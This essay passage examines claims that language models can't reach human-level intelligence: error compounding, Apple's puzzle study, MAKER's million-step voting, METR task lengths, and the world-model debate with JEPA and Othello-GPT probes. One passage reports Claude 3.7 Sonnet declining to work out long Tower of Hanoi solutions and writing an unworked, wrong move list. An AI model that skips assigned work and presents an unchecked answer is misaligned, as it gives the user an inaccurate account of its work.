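Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated their conclusion in an article for psychologists, where they say that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. They present the theorem as established and do not answer Guerzhoy's objection. They also argue separately that when researchers analyse computational models of abilities such as reasoning and planning, they find the models either tractable but narrow, or general but intractable. This is a serious problem for the theories cognitive scientists have written down so far, but it doesn't show that training can't produce a tractable program that nobody knows how to write. If human cognition is itself tractable, as is commonly assumed, at least one such program exists.

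The 2024 paper also contains a more modest argument, directed at companies that call human-level AI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who makes this claim must prove that a tractable way of building such AI exists and that they have it. This asks for too much, since Krizhevsky and colleagues had no proof that their network would learn to recognise photographs. But the companies should give some evidence that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy's rebuttal doesn't provide any, because it shows only that the paper's proof fails to rule out human-level AI.

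The mathematical result is still informative. As Guerzhoy puts it, the proof shows that under standard assumptions some functions that are easy to sample are not learnable by systems like language models. But the reduction doesn't cover a method that may return programs much longer than the shortest perfect one, because in the chance case a program longer than k might predict y well. Developers routinely train networks larger than the task requires. Results from cryptography also cover methods that may return longer programs, though they rest on the stronger assumption that secure ciphers exist.

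Nobody has proved that human-level AI *can* be learned from data either. The lack of a precise definition is an obstacle here too, and success on today's tests doesn't prove that a system would succeed in all situations. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a human-level language system, they will probably demonstrate it before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.

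## The argument that errors must compound

A language model that almost never makes a mistake can still fail nearly every time if the task is long enough. Yann LeCun turned this into an argument against all autoregressive models. His slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun (2024)) declare such models "doomed" for this reason:

1. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
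2. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.
3. This probability falls exponentially as n grows, so long answers are almost always wrong.

According to the slide, the problem is also "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If e is 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. A reasoning model may write 50,000 tokens before it answers, so at this error rate it would practically never be right.

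But reasoning models usually get more accurate when they write more. Either e is far smaller than one in a thousand or the formula doesn't describe what they do.

### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, so any fault must lie in the premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: errors are independent, the error rate is the same at every position, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the first, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. His slides for a New York University seminar also state it as a condition, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

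The argument depends less on independence than on its other two premises. Let e be the chance that a token is wrong given that every earlier token was right. If e is the same at every position, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, whether or not the errors are independent.

If the error rate falls quickly enough as the text goes on, a long answer can still be likely to contain no errors. Suppose the chance of a first error at token i is 0.1/i², which is 10% at the first token, 2.5% at the second and so on. Then even an endless answer would have an 84% chance of containing no error. If the rate rises, long answers are more likely to contain an error than LeCun's formula implies.

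The premise about recovery is the weakest. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes 418, checks the result and corrects it to 408. The chance of a correct final answer fell and then rose again, which is impossible under the formula. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gwern made this point about chains of thought in 2023. LeCun could reply that e should count only errors the model never corrects. That would answer the objection, but this e could be far smaller than the rate of ordinary slips, and the argument includes no estimate of it.

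Miranda suggests a simple model that allows recovery from errors. At each step, a system on the right track leaves it with probability e, and a system off the track returns with probability r. As the text gets longer, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e), which is about 91% if e = 0.001 and r = 0.01. Miranda proposes testing whether this model or LeCun's better fits a language model working with a proof checker, but reports no results yet.

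Still, a model may have trouble recovering from its mistakes. In pretraining it continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, so it may meet situations unlike anything it trained on. Samy Bengio and colleagues described this problem, called exposure bias, in 2015. Reinforcement learning reduces it, because the model trains on its own attempts and can earn a reward for one that goes wrong and then recovers. LeCun told Fridman that further training can correct the errors on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the number of possible prompts is enormous.

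### Why the error rate isn't constant

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors matter at only a few places in a text. Most tokens follow almost automatically from the words just before them. A small share, which they call key tokens, depends on facts or on something much earlier in the text. They replace LeCun's formula with one that has two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

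Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate for the other tokens. In one cited study, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context.

Concentrating the errors on key tokens doesn't by itself make a perfect text more likely. Suppose a 10,000-token text has 900 key tokens and an average error rate of one in a thousand, with every error on a key token. Then e_key is about 1.1%, and the chance of a perfect text is still about 0.004%, almost exactly what LeCun's formula gives. The new formula gives better odds only if k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, and that for some tasks k stops growing once the model has made the main decisions. But if key tokens were always 9% of the text, k would grow in proportion to n. Their best evidence for slower growth is that one method compressed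 a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but this concerns reading long texts rather than writing them. They say that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured errors directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models to work without tools on three tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of an alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. For most problem lengths they set 100 problems, and they marked an answer wrong if it contained even one wrong symbol.

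LeCun's formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task, because accuracy fell *faster* than it predicts. It stayed nearly perfect for short strings and then dropped steeply at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 symbols. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with another formula:

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

N is the length of the string, β₀ is the basic error rate, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra symbol. If α is 1, the formula reduces to LeCun's. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10. Several other curves fitted about as well, so the data establish the steep drop but not its exact shape or its cause.

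For example, with β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.05, a model gets 95% of 50-symbol strings right, 29% of 100-symbol strings, and almost no 150-symbol strings.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Arbuzov and colleagues write mainly about ordinary text and reasoning, where many wordings are acceptable and a later sentence can correct an earlier one. Hou and colleagues use tasks in which every symbol is a key token and the answer has no room for corrections. A model can therefore write a coherent ten-page report and still fail to copy a few hundred shifted letters.

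Under the steeper formula, cutting a long string into pieces would greatly improve accuracy. In the example above, a model that starts afresh every 25 symbols would get 95% of the 150-symbol strings right. Cutting the string would not help under LeCun's formula, because the model would still have to get the same number of symbols right at the same error rate.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known evidence of such a collapse comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them.

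| Puzzle | Goal | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move the stack to another peg | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across without leaving an actor with a rival's agent | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

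Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models don't develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

Errors compounding at a constant rate can't explain these results. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just under 80% of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Eight disks take about twice as many moves, so at a constant error rate it would have solved a little under 64% of those puzzles, but it solved almost none. It could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet it went wrong by about the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

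In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the study to confirm his argument since 1998 that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data. He called it embarrassing that the models couldn't solve a puzzle that a program had solved in 1957, and thought the chance of such models reaching AGI was "truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability.

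Critics found two faults in the experiment. First, some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At ten tokens a move, a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 82,000 tokens, but the models could use only 64,000. The second fault was worse. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen (2025) made both points in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written largely by Claude. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called the paper a joke full of errors, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, mocked the people who had cited it. But both faults were real, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the impossible river crossings.

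The revision didn't change the main result, because the collapse comes earlier. Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that eight disks need only 255 moves, well within the limit. In those puzzles, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

Lawrence Chan repeated part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) and found a simpler explanation for the shorter chains of thought. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct general procedure, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. Because the model declined to do the work, these failures don't show that it couldn't. This explanation accounts less well for the failures at seven and eight disks.

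Chan and Lawsen also note that the models can write a program that solves the puzzle. With 15 disks, the full list has 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens. A program that prints the list might take 200 tokens. Even if LeCun's formula is right and e is one in a thousand, the model would write the program correctly about 82% of the time. A computer could then run the program to print the full list.

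Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would hide the ability they wanted to test, and Marcus calls the use of code a win for combining neural networks with symbols. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the conclusion to models without tools, and most systems people now use for long tasks have tools.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without letting the model run code. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI had not trained to write long chains of thought. Their system, called MAKER, works like this:

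1. A program gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It asks only for the next move and the resulting position.
2. The program discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since such replies are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh copy of the model, which has no record of the earlier moves.

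If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on the same wrong answer, the correct answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a single run of a million moves would succeed about once in 10⁴⁵⁵ attempts. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong decision at each step falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. A required lead of four votes would make it feasible to complete a task about a thousand times longer. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

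The voting has to happen at every step. If each copy made a hundred moves before a vote, two copies would agree less often, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves between votes.

Voting also fails if the model tends to make the same mistake. If it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23% of the time, which is worse than not voting. Meyerson and colleagues were fortunate that GPT-4.1 mini, run twice on the same 10,000 moves, never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

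The system around the model accounts for much of the success. The researchers decided what counted as a step, and an ordinary program stored the position and counted the votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy, though it was the one that models most often suggested when asked. With that strategy, each move is easy, and the difficulty is in making a million of them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the success to breaking up the task and cross-checking each part, and calls the same depth "catastrophic" for a single agent.

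MAKER refutes the claim that a system whose every move comes from a language model must fail at very long tasks. It doesn't refute the claim that a model working alone goes wrong in long procedures, and Meyerson and colleagues cite that weakness as their reason for building it. It is still unclear whether the method extends to less orderly work. Nobody can write down in advance the million steps of running a hospital, and Meyerson and colleagues leave the problem of discovering a plan, which they call insight, mostly to future work. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, they let the model divide up the task itself, and they describe the results as promising.

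### How long a task agents can complete

Real work is rarely as uniform as a puzzle, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2025, using mostly software tasks, METR estimated the length of task that each model could finish half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed the puzzle with eight disks, the length was about an hour. The figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As of late 2026, the leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

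METR's early results still partly resemble LeCun's formula, because they roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work, as Toby Ord pointed out in 2025. If a model completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant rate implies that it completes 80% of tasks that take 19 minutes. METR's estimate of that 80% length for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. So errors do seem to compound, at least when each model works with a fixed setup. But the failure rate falls with each generation of models, and nothing in LeCun's argument implies that it should stop falling at any particular level.

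These figures come from tasks where an agent can run its code and see whether it works, so they probably overstate how long an agent can work in fields without such feedback. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many jobs, and the tasks a model can complete 99% of the time are much shorter.

### What kind of limit remains

If a checker can reliably reject every wrong step, the chance of success no longer falls exponentially with the number of steps. A system that gets each step right with probability p needs 1/p attempts per step on average, so n steps take about n/p attempts. At p = 0.5, a task of a million steps takes about two million attempts, which more computation can provide.

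Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, shows how much difference error correction can make. At ten tokens a line, a model writing the proof's 17 million lines in one go would need an error rate below about four in a billion per token to have an even chance of making no mistake. A proof checker makes such accuracy unnecessary, because Lean reports the steps it rejects and an author can repair them.

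The argument is much stronger where nobody can check the steps, where the model repeats the same mistake, or where a mistake can't be undone. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person may notice the error but can't reverse it. For such work, a low error rate per step isn't enough, and the task length at which a system becomes unreliable may be hard to predict. Marcus is right that a model's success with six disks was a poor guide to its performance with eight.

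Even there, the argument sets a limit only at a given error rate. It doesn't identify a task that no setting of the weights could perform, so it doesn't show that the architecture makes any task impossible. LeCun's exception for "a major redesign" also leaves the scope of his claim unclear. If checking, voting and running code count as a redesign, he is saying only that a model can't write very long answers reliably without them. If they don't, MAKER is a counterexample, because the network inside it still produces one token at a time.

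## The argument that language models lack a world model

Marcus and LeCun both argue that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, a picture of the current situation. A system that has one can catch many of its own mistakes. For example, if delivery software has a record that a van is already in Leeds, it can reject a plan that begins by driving the van there. But Marcus and LeCun mean different things by "world model", and researchers who look inside neural networks use the term in a third way.

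### Three meanings of "world model"

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of entities. A customer database is one, and so is the part of a video game that tracks where each character stands. He thinks even ants have one, because a wandering ant keeps track of its position and can walk straight home.

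LeCun defines a world model as a function that predicts the next state, s′ = f(s, a), from the present state s and an imagined action a. In *World Models*, the slides for his April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) adds that it should predict an abstract description of the outcome rather than every detail, and that it should not be a simulator, a digital twin or a video generator.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, look for an internal state that they can read out and that drives the network's behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model?* (2025) calls for criteria that are experimentally testable and not trivial to meet. For example, a network that merely copied a description of the world from its input shouldn't qualify.

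Suppose a story mentions a cup on a table. To have a world model in Marcus's sense, a language model must keep a record of where the cup is and update it when someone moves the cup. In LeCun's sense, it must predict that a push will send the cup over the edge. In the interpretability sense, researchers must find the cup's position in the network's internal numbers, and changing those numbers must change what the network writes about the cup.

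A system can have one of these without the others. A database, for example, records things but doesn't predict anything. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network can also predict accurately without capturing the structure behind the data.

### The argument

Marcus's and LeCun's arguments share an outline:

1. Human-level intelligence requires a world model.
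2. Language models have no world model, or can't learn one from text.
3. Therefore language models can't reach human-level intelligence.

Marcus mostly argues that existing language models lack a world model, which by itself implies nothing about future language models. LeCun claims that a model can't learn a world model from text. That claim applies to future models too, but only to those trained on text alone.

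The conclusion also follows only if "world model" means the same thing throughout. If it means any way of keeping track of what has happened, premise 1 is easy to accept, since following a story requires that, but premise 2 is doubtful. If it means an explicit data structure like a database, premise 2 is easy to accept but premise 1 is doubtful. Neither definition makes both premises easy to accept.

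### Does human-level intelligence require a world model?

LeCun's main argument is about planning. To get from his New York office to Paris, he has to reach an airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. At each level, he predicts what an action will lead to and chooses accordingly. He says that agents built on language models go directly from a situation to an action without predicting the consequences, which he told an audience at Brown University "might be dangerous".

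At the computer vision conference ECCV in September 2026, he also said that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving still have no car that can drive itself everywhere (雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, "Yann LeCun's 10,000-character lecture"). He thinks people learn quickly because they already have a model of how objects move.

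Marcus draws on cognitive psychology. When people read a scene in the children's book *Farmer Boy* in which a Mr. Thompson shouts and slaps his pockets, they form a mental picture of him, the boy Almanzo and a wallet, and update it with each sentence.

Some roboticists have rejected premise 1. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU could answer questions about toy blocks by consulting a model of them, but such handmade models couldn't cope with realistic scenes. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them and declared that "the world is its own best model", according to Quanta Magazine. A robot can often look again instead of consulting a stored model, which works well for avoiding a chair but not for planning a trip to Paris, because the airport isn't in view.

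The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a different objection in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that people have world models only in a loose sense, as "complicated messy thought patterns" that approximate a tidy ideal when they work well. He put the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A test of one child is weak evidence, but if the child has a world model, then mistakes like GPT-3's don't show that a system lacks one.

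Alexander also suggested that language models might become very capable without working the way people do. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat chess grandmasters would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Marcus himself calls it "actually astonishing" that language models get as far as they do without explicit world models. But as they improve without such models, the case that human-level intelligence requires them becomes weaker.

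### Do language models have one?

Marcus gives two kinds of evidence that language models lack a world model. The structural evidence is that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores everything about Mr. Thompson, or to the procedure that updates this information. That is true, but neuroscientists can't point to such a place in a reader's brain either, and Marcus thinks readers do have world models.

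Marcus's other evidence is a collection of errors, mostly from the first half of 2025. ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although his birthplace is on the first page of his Wikipedia entry. Grok 3 lost a game of tic-tac-toe that used the letters y and z and kept playing without noticing. Claude, running a small shop in an Anthropic experiment, said it would stop offering discount codes but brought them back within days. He relies most on chess, in which models that could recite the rules still made illegal moves.

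These errors are relevant because his definition requires a stable record. They show that the models didn't keep one reliably, but the models may still have kept a record with mistakes in it, and an unreliable record can improve.

Marcus accepted in 2022 that GPT-3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-2, but saw "no reason whatsoever" to think it had gained a model of the world. Alexander replied that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that later GPT models would never solve. He suggested that modelling the world might be one of the deepest levels of pattern-matching, which a network develops as it grows. As evidence, he noted that one part of the brain can often take over from another, and that human abilities appeared within about five million years, probably too short a time for a fundamentally new design. He called himself "close to 50-50" on whether this was right,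 but he only needed to show that Marcus hadn't ruled it out.

### Symbols or a learned predictor

Marcus and LeCun would repair language models in different ways. Marcus wants explicit, symbolic world models like those in ordinary software, while LeCun wants a neural network to learn its world model by observation. Marcus says he isn't clear how LeCun defines "world model".

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It addresses a problem with predicting video pixel by pixel, which is that the film so far often doesn't determine what comes next. If a camera is filming the corner of a room, nothing in the current frame shows whether somebody is about to walk in. A JEPA doesn't try to predict the picture:

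1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns what the system has observed into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. A predictor uses this list to estimate the representation of something the system hasn't seen, such as a hidden part of the picture or the next moment. In a world model, the predictor also receives an action.
3. An encoder computes the actual representation of the unseen part, and training reduces the difference between the two.

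The encoder can therefore represent a tree without recording how each leaf flutters. But it could also produce the same numbers for every input, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and prevent it with a second training objective that forces the representations to differ. To plan, the system uses the predictor to test sequences of actions and picks one that should end close to the goal.

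Litman (2026) explains in *The Annotated JEPA* that LeCun designed JEPA for images and video because text doesn't have the same problem of irrelevant detail. A JEPA's representation has no labelled entry for each object, so Marcus might not count it as a world model. LeCun conceded at ECCV that the cars closest to driving themselves rely more on explicit, engineered world models than on learning from recorded drivers. Engineering the world model explicitly is closer to Marcus's approach than to LeCun's.

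LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company wants to model continuous, noisy data of any kind, including video and industrial sensor readings. One of LeCun's examples is the Airbus A380, whose 25,000 sensors together take 125 million measurements a second. The long-term aim is agents that can plan complex actions and do new tasks without being trained for them.

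JEPAs are improving but are far from that aim. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a JEPA for controlling robots that succeeded at 89.7% of tasks involving contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On long tasks, the success rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

### LeCun's sum

LeCun supports the claim that text is not enough by comparing the text that a large model trains on with what a child has seen by the age of four:

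- **Text:** 30 trillion tokens (about 20 trillion words) × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes
- **Sight:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes a second ≈ 115 terabytes

Reading the text would take a person 400,000 years. The figure for sight is based on an assumed rate of about one byte a second for each of the two million optic nerve fibres.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of about 14,000 novels. Each retina compresses the signals from 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells into about a million nerve fibres, but one moment still looks much like the next. Some of this repetition is useful, because a learner can predict one thing from another only if they overlap, but a terabyte of sight may still teach less than a terabyte of text.

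People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes and still reach human-level intelligence. The two auditory nerves have about 60,000 fibres, so at a byte a second each, hearing supplies only about 3.5 terabytes by the age of four. Touch adds more, but it uses far fewer fibres than sight. Human-level intelligence therefore requires far less than 100 terabytes of sensory data. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children also handle objects, move around and learn what their actions do.

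LeCun's research also suggests that the amount of data isn't decisive. V-JEPA 2, which his team built at Meta, was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun says it has learned some common sense about physics, but he also says no robot comes close to clearing a table as well as a ten-year-old. So either its method of learning is still much worse than a child's, or children have something else, such as practice at acting in the world or evolved abilities.

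LeCun has a separate argument about models that train on images as well as text. According to his 2026 slides, models that predict tokens "simply do not work" with continuous, noisy data such as video. He is objecting to how these models learn, so training them on more video would not answer him. As stated, the claim is too strong, because the best models got nearly all of Humanity's First Exam right on a single try, including questions about pictures. Their errors were mostly in visual perception, which fits a weaker claim that they handle continuous, noisy data less well than text.

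### A small model that beat larger ones

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) compares next-token prediction with a JEPA trained on text. It starts from an observation other researchers made in 2024 that, as models get larger, those trained on text and those trained on images represent the world in increasingly similar ways.

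To measure the similarity, they took 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they listed the ten captions that the text model placed closest to its caption and the ten images that a vision model, DINOv2, placed closest to the image itself. The score is the average share of captions in the first list whose images are in the second, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
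|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA trained on two masked copies of the same text | 109 million | 0.088 |

The best JEPA learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of one image. The descriptions share a scene but differ in wording, so training favors keeping information about the scene and discarding the wording. A model that predicts the next token works within a single text, where wording and style help predict what comes next. The next-token model needed about 42 times as many training samples as the JEPA to reach the same score (900 million versus 21.6 million).

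Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* ("Yann LeCun may have proof that an LLM's size"), quotes an AI influencer's verdict that LeCun was right. But the result is evidence against next-token prediction as a training objective, not against learning from text, because the JEPA was trained without images and did much better than next-token prediction on the same texts. If anything, the scores count against the idea that text can't teach a model how the visual world is organised, since even Qwen2.5-72B scored about 15 times chance.

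Images did indirectly help the JEPA. Each image came with three texts, two of them written by a captioning model that was given the image. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when Balestriero and LeCun used only the original text and a paraphrase by a model that wasn't given the image. The JEPA's training also required labels showing which texts described the same image, which ordinary text doesn't have. This help doesn't fully explain the advantage over next-token prediction, which barely improved in another experiment when trained on pairs of captions of the same image.

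The JEPA's lead over the large models is also somewhat fragile. Its score of 0.184 is an average of three training runs, and a fourth run with a different setting scored only 0.121. The average of all four, 0.168, is still higher than Qwen2.5-72B's score.

More importantly, the score measures which things a model treats as similar. A high score doesn't show that a model can keep a record up to date, as Marcus requires, or predict the result of an action. Balestriero and LeCun say their theory doesn't cover the predictors that LeCun calls world models. They call next-token prediction a "remarkably inefficient" way to get matching representations, which is a claim about resources and much weaker than a claim of impossibility.

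### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the argument a narrower target. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, claims that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing the basic principles of a new scientific theory. His example is Einstein's general relativity:

1. Einstein couldn't have found his principles by generalising from data, because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data there were.
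2. He couldn't have deduced them, because they were the premises of his deductions.
3. He found them by imagining a physical experience. In a closed box accelerating through empty space, dropped objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth, so he concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.
4. Language models can't simulate physical experience, so they can't make this kind of jump.

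Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the rest of the theory if someone gave it the principles. He proposes adding interactive world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates an environment that an agent can act in. LeCun wants world models too, but he rejects generative ones like Genie.

The weakest step in Zahavy's argument is the inference from how Einstein made his jump to how anyone must make one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck needed no imagined experience to propose that energy comes in packets, E = hν. They still think language models lack a physical penalty for being wrong. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new axioms. If there are several routes, a model that can't take Einstein's might take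 another. Zahavy's argument supports the claim that current models lack one mechanism of discovery, but to show that they are "structurally incapable", Zahavy would have to show that no training could supply that mechanism or a substitute.

### What would refute the claim

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The bet was a poor test of whether GPT-4 had a world model, since people make such mistakes too.

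Marcus has since said that working out the rules of chess should be "table stakes for AGI", which makes it a minimum requirement rather than a proof. He accepts as solid a 2023 result in which researchers found a model of the board inside a network in the board game Othello, but says nobody has found anything similar in a more complex case. By that standard, his claim would be false if researchers could read a language model's internal record of a long, unfamiliar story and found that it stayed correct throughout. He would have to say beforehand whether a learned record counts as a world model. If only a classical data structure counts, language models lack a world model by definition, and he would need to show that human-level intelligence requires that kind of world model.

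LeCun's claim about text would be false if a model trained only on text reached human level, but developers have little reason to limit training to text. His everyday examples make better tests. A token-predicting model trained on text, video and robot actions might learn to drive in 20 hours or fill a dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen. LeCun would have to say in advance whether that would prove him wrong or he would no longer call it a language model. His advice to "abandon generative models" suggests that such a model's success should count against him.

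Zahavy's claim could be tested by training a model only on texts from before 1907, when Einstein had the idea, and seeing whether it can arrive at the same principle, but this would be expensive. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes a cheaper test, using problems where a program can compute the default answer and a certificate rules that answer out.

Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and he suggested beating a ten-year-old as the standard. He also gave a 66% chance that the first AGI would descend from deep learning without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic systems that Marcus recommends. But he gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further change of approach beyond basics such as sensors and a longer memory.

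## Experiments that look for world models inside language models

Chess is a convenient test case for world models because the board has only 64 squares and the rules are exact. A language model receives a game as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", without a board. If it has a record of where the pieces stand, it must have computed that record from the moves. Researchers have three ways of looking for such a record.

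### Probes, interventions and consistency tests

As a language model processes text, each layer passes lists of numbers called activations to the next. A probe is a small separate program that estimates the state of the world from these numbers. Researchers run thousands of board games through the model, save its activations, and train the probe to predict the piece on each square. They then test the probe on new games. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible piece, it multiplies every activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the piece with the highest total.

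If a linear probe succeeds, the activations contain the board in a form that later layers could easily use, though those layers may still ignore it. A more powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. Researchers check for this by running the same probe on a network with random weights.

An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads a different board, for example one without the white queen, but doesn't change the text of the game. If the model then stops moving the queen, the changed activations must affect its choice of move. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have changed the wrong activations or damaged others.

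A consistency test uses only the model's outputs. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that tracks positions should allow the same continuations after each of them. If two positions differ, it should allow at least one continuation from one position that it rejects from the other. A failure shows that the model's behaviour doesn't fit any single coherent world, but it doesn't show why. The model may have no record of the position, or it may have one and misuse it.

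### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which discs are black. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, with one token for each square. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. In new games its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that began with the fourth.

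A two-layer probe correctly identified the contents of 98.3% of squares from the trained network's activations, compared with about 74% from an untrained network's. Li and colleagues then flipped single discs in the trained network's internal representation of the board and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, which can't have appeared in the training data.

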